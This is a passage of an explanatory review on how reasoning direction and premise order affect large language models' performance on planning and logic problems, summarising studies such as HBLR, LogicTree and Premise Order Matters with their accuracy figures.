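GPT-4o's forward scores are out of date. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) finds that Gemini reasoning models solve Blocksworld problems with plans close to the shortest possible. They also do well on an equivalent network problem, which is unlikely to have been in their training data in that form. But these tests cover only planning from start to goal. No one appears to have published a rerun of the comparison between forward, backward and flipped planning on reasoning models, so it is unclear whether the backward deficit remains.

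A rerun would also need a different design, because a model that reasons before answering could ignore the instruction to plan backward. It could search forward from the start and reverse the finished plan, and its score would then not measure backward planning. The experimenter would have to check the reasoning for this, or prevent the model from reasoning before it answers.

Some newer models still have trouble with direction even when the prompt contains everything they need. *The Position Curse* (2026) tests whether models can find the item at a given position in a list, counting from the beginning or the end. On 20-item lists, accuracy from the beginning rose from 22.9% for the 2-billion-weight Qwen3.5 to 83.9% for the 9-billion-weight version, and larger Gemma and GPT models were nearly perfect. All three families remained unreliable when counting from the end. The 4-billion-weight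 Qwen3.5 tended to give the same few answers regardless of the position requested, which looks more like a surface mapping than faulty counting.

### Chaining forward and backward

Deduction offers the same choice of direction as planning. Suppose that Anna is a baker, and that three rules hold:

1. Every baker gets up early.
2. Everyone who gets up early goes to bed early.
3. Everyone who goes to bed early misses the late news.

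Suppose the question is whether Anna misses the late news. Forward chaining starts from the given fact that Anna is a baker and concludes that she gets up early (rule 1), so she goes to bed early (rule 2), so she misses the news (rule 3). Backward chaining starts from the question. By rule 3, it's enough to show that Anna goes to bed early. By rule 2, it's enough to show that she gets up early, and by rule 1, that she is a baker, which is given.

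Forward and backward chaining both take three steps here. If there were ten more rules about what bakers do, forward chaining would have ten more conclusions to draw, but backward chaining wouldn't use them. Backward chaining would have ten more conditions to check if there were ten more reasons why people miss the late news. As with routes, the direction that takes less work depends on where the branches are.

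Backward chaining leaves the rules unchanged. It uses rule 1 to conclude that being a baker would be enough to show that someone gets up early, not that everyone who gets up early is a baker.

*From Hypothesis to Premises* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) introduces HBLR, a method in which a language model reasons backward from a conclusion. HBLR translates a sentence into formal logic only if it is confident in the translation, and otherwise leaves it in English. It then assumes the conclusion is true and has the model derive a new hypothesis from the conclusion and the premises. If the premises support this hypothesis, the answer is "true", and if they contradict it, the answer is "false". Otherwise the new hypothesis replaces the old one and the step repeats. If this doesn't settle the answer within a set number of rounds, HBLR answers "unknown".

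To measure the effect of direction, one experiment replaced HBLR's backward part with ordinary forward chain-of-thought reasoning and kept the step that checks for mistakes. The backward version did better on all five collections of logic problems, by an average of 5.7 points. The largest gain was on ProofWriter, a set of problems made of facts and rules like those about Anna, where accuracy was 81.2% with forward reasoning and 89.4% with backward reasoning. HBLR also wasted fewer steps on ProofWriter, where 81.6% of its reasoning was useful, compared with 59.1% for an earlier forward method.

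Besides reversing the direction, the backward version works in rounds with a fixed stopping rule. That rule is not logically strict, because it treats proving a premise and disproving it alike. Showing that Anna is a baker proves that she gets up early, but showing that she isn't a baker doesn't disprove it, since she might get up early for some other reason. The accuracy figures count only final answers, so they don't measure how often a correct answer rested on a faulty proof.

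He and Roy (2025), in *LogicTree*, checked the proofs by hand and found a slight advantage for the forward direction. They compared an earlier backward-chaining method, LAMBADA, with a forward search that explores several lines of reasoning:

| Model | Backward chaining | Forward tree search | LogicTree |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 65.5% | 66.5% | 75.7% |
| GPT-4o | 81.6% | 83.1% | 95.6% |
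| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 83.4% | 93.2% |

On ProofWriter, forward search scored 91.0% with GPT-4o and backward chaining scored 86.7%, even though HBLR's backward version had its largest lead there. On PrOntoQA-OOD, backward chaining scored higher, 93.5% to 86.5%. How a method organizes the search seems to matter at least as much as its direction.

He and Roy also compared the methods step by step. Backward chaining was better at choosing relevant rules, because it checks them one at a time against a known target. Forward search was better at drawing the right conclusion from the rules it had chosen. They suggest that forward search may have this advantage because training text mostly argues from premises to conclusions, which is close to Ren and colleagues' explanation for plans. Their own method, LogicTree, reasons forward but takes a backward step when it gets stuck. If a rule has two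 conditions and only one is established, LogicTree identifies the missing fact and looks for it among the given facts and those it has already derived.

Working backward from a question can also reveal that the problem doesn't give enough information to answer it. If John gave Mary 3 apples and the question is how many he had at first, a solver working backward finds that it needs the number he has left, which is missing. Liu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Thinking Enhances Missing Information Detection in Large Language Models*, prompted models to list what the answer would require and check each item against the text. On school problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo's detection of incomplete problems rose from 30.8% to 82.7%, with little change in how often it accepted complete ones. GPT-5 had less room to improve, and its overall accuracy rose from 93.3% to 96.2% on these problems and from 81.2%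 to 90.1% on harder ones. Each set appears to contain only about 100 problems, so GPT-5's gain on the school problems is about three problems.

Planning purely from the goal can overlook what the solver already has. *BAR* (2025), which describes an agent that plays Minecraft, points out that an agent reasoning back from a diamond pickaxe to its ingredients ignores the current state of the world. The paper's agent therefore has a separate component to keep its plan consistent with that state.

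### Changing only the order of the premises

The order of the rules about Anna doesn't affect what follows from them. A model with a procedure for deduction should therefore do about equally well with every order, though some orders may make the next rule harder to find. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, using made-up rules such as "if ore, then shole".

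They describe each order by Kendall's τ. Compare every pair of rules, and let a be the number of pairs that appear in the order in which the proof uses them and b the number that appear the other way round. Then

τ = (a − b) ÷ (a + b).

Listing the rules about Anna as 1, 2, 3 gives τ = 1, and 3, 2, 1 gives τ = −1. The order 2, 1, 3 has two pairs in order and one reversed, so τ = 1/3. These are the results for proofs that need 12 rules, with no irrelevant rules added:

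| τ | GPT-4 Turbo | PaLM 2-L | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (order of the proof) | 96.5% | 88.0% | 30.0% | 16.5% |
| 0.5 | 76.0% | 74.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 0 | 82.0% | 65.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| −0.5 | 84.5% | 59.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% |
| −1 (reversed) | 84.0% | 57.5% | 1.5% | 0.5% |

Every model did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof used them. With other orders, most of the models erred most often by inventing a fact that let them apply the next rule on the list. The position of the relevant rules in the prompt hardly mattered. When Chen and colleagues added ten irrelevant rules and moved the relevant ones from the beginning to the end, PaLM 2-L's accuracy on eight-rule proofs in forward order changed by only one point.

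GPT-4 Turbo did better with the rules fully reversed than with the rules mildly shuffled. In a reversed list, the next rule needed for backward chaining is always the next one down, so the model may have been chaining backward. A regular order may also simply be easier to follow. PaLM 2-L did not do better with the reversed rules than with the mildly shuffled ones.

These drops occur without any inversion, since the facts, the question and the answer stay the same. An inverse problem usually changes the order of the information too, as when the bakery's final count moves from the answer into the text, so some of the gap between forward and inverse accuracy may come from the reordering alone.

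The effect also appears in school mathematics. Chen and colleagues reordered the sentences of 220 GSM8K problems by hand, and GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%. It still solved 89.9% of the problems it had solved in their original order. Some of the drop may not be a failure of reasoning. In one problem, about a bumper car rink, the new order places "The rink also has yellow cars" just before "They have 3 times the number of blue cars as they have green cars". GPT-4 Turbo took "they" to mean the yellow cars, which is a fairly natural reading.

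People also prefer premises in an order that lets them draw a conclusion at each step, but Chen and colleagues judge models to be much more affected by the order.

Later results are mixed. When *RiddleBench* (2025) shuffled the clues, the reasoning model QwQ-32B lost 6.7 points on puzzles about family relations and 3.7 on seating arrangements. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) found that the order of the conditions significantly affected accuracy on every type of problem, but shuffling helped on one type. Grouping related conditions together had probably led the models to settle on a wrong structure early.

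*Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests the effects of premise order and wording separately, using problems about which object is in front of which. Shuffling the premises now has little effect on GPT models, changing their accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting the premises with the converse relation, so that "A is in front of B" becomes "B is behind A", lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 for GPT-5. Neither change alters the correct answer, and the prompt contains every fact in both cases.
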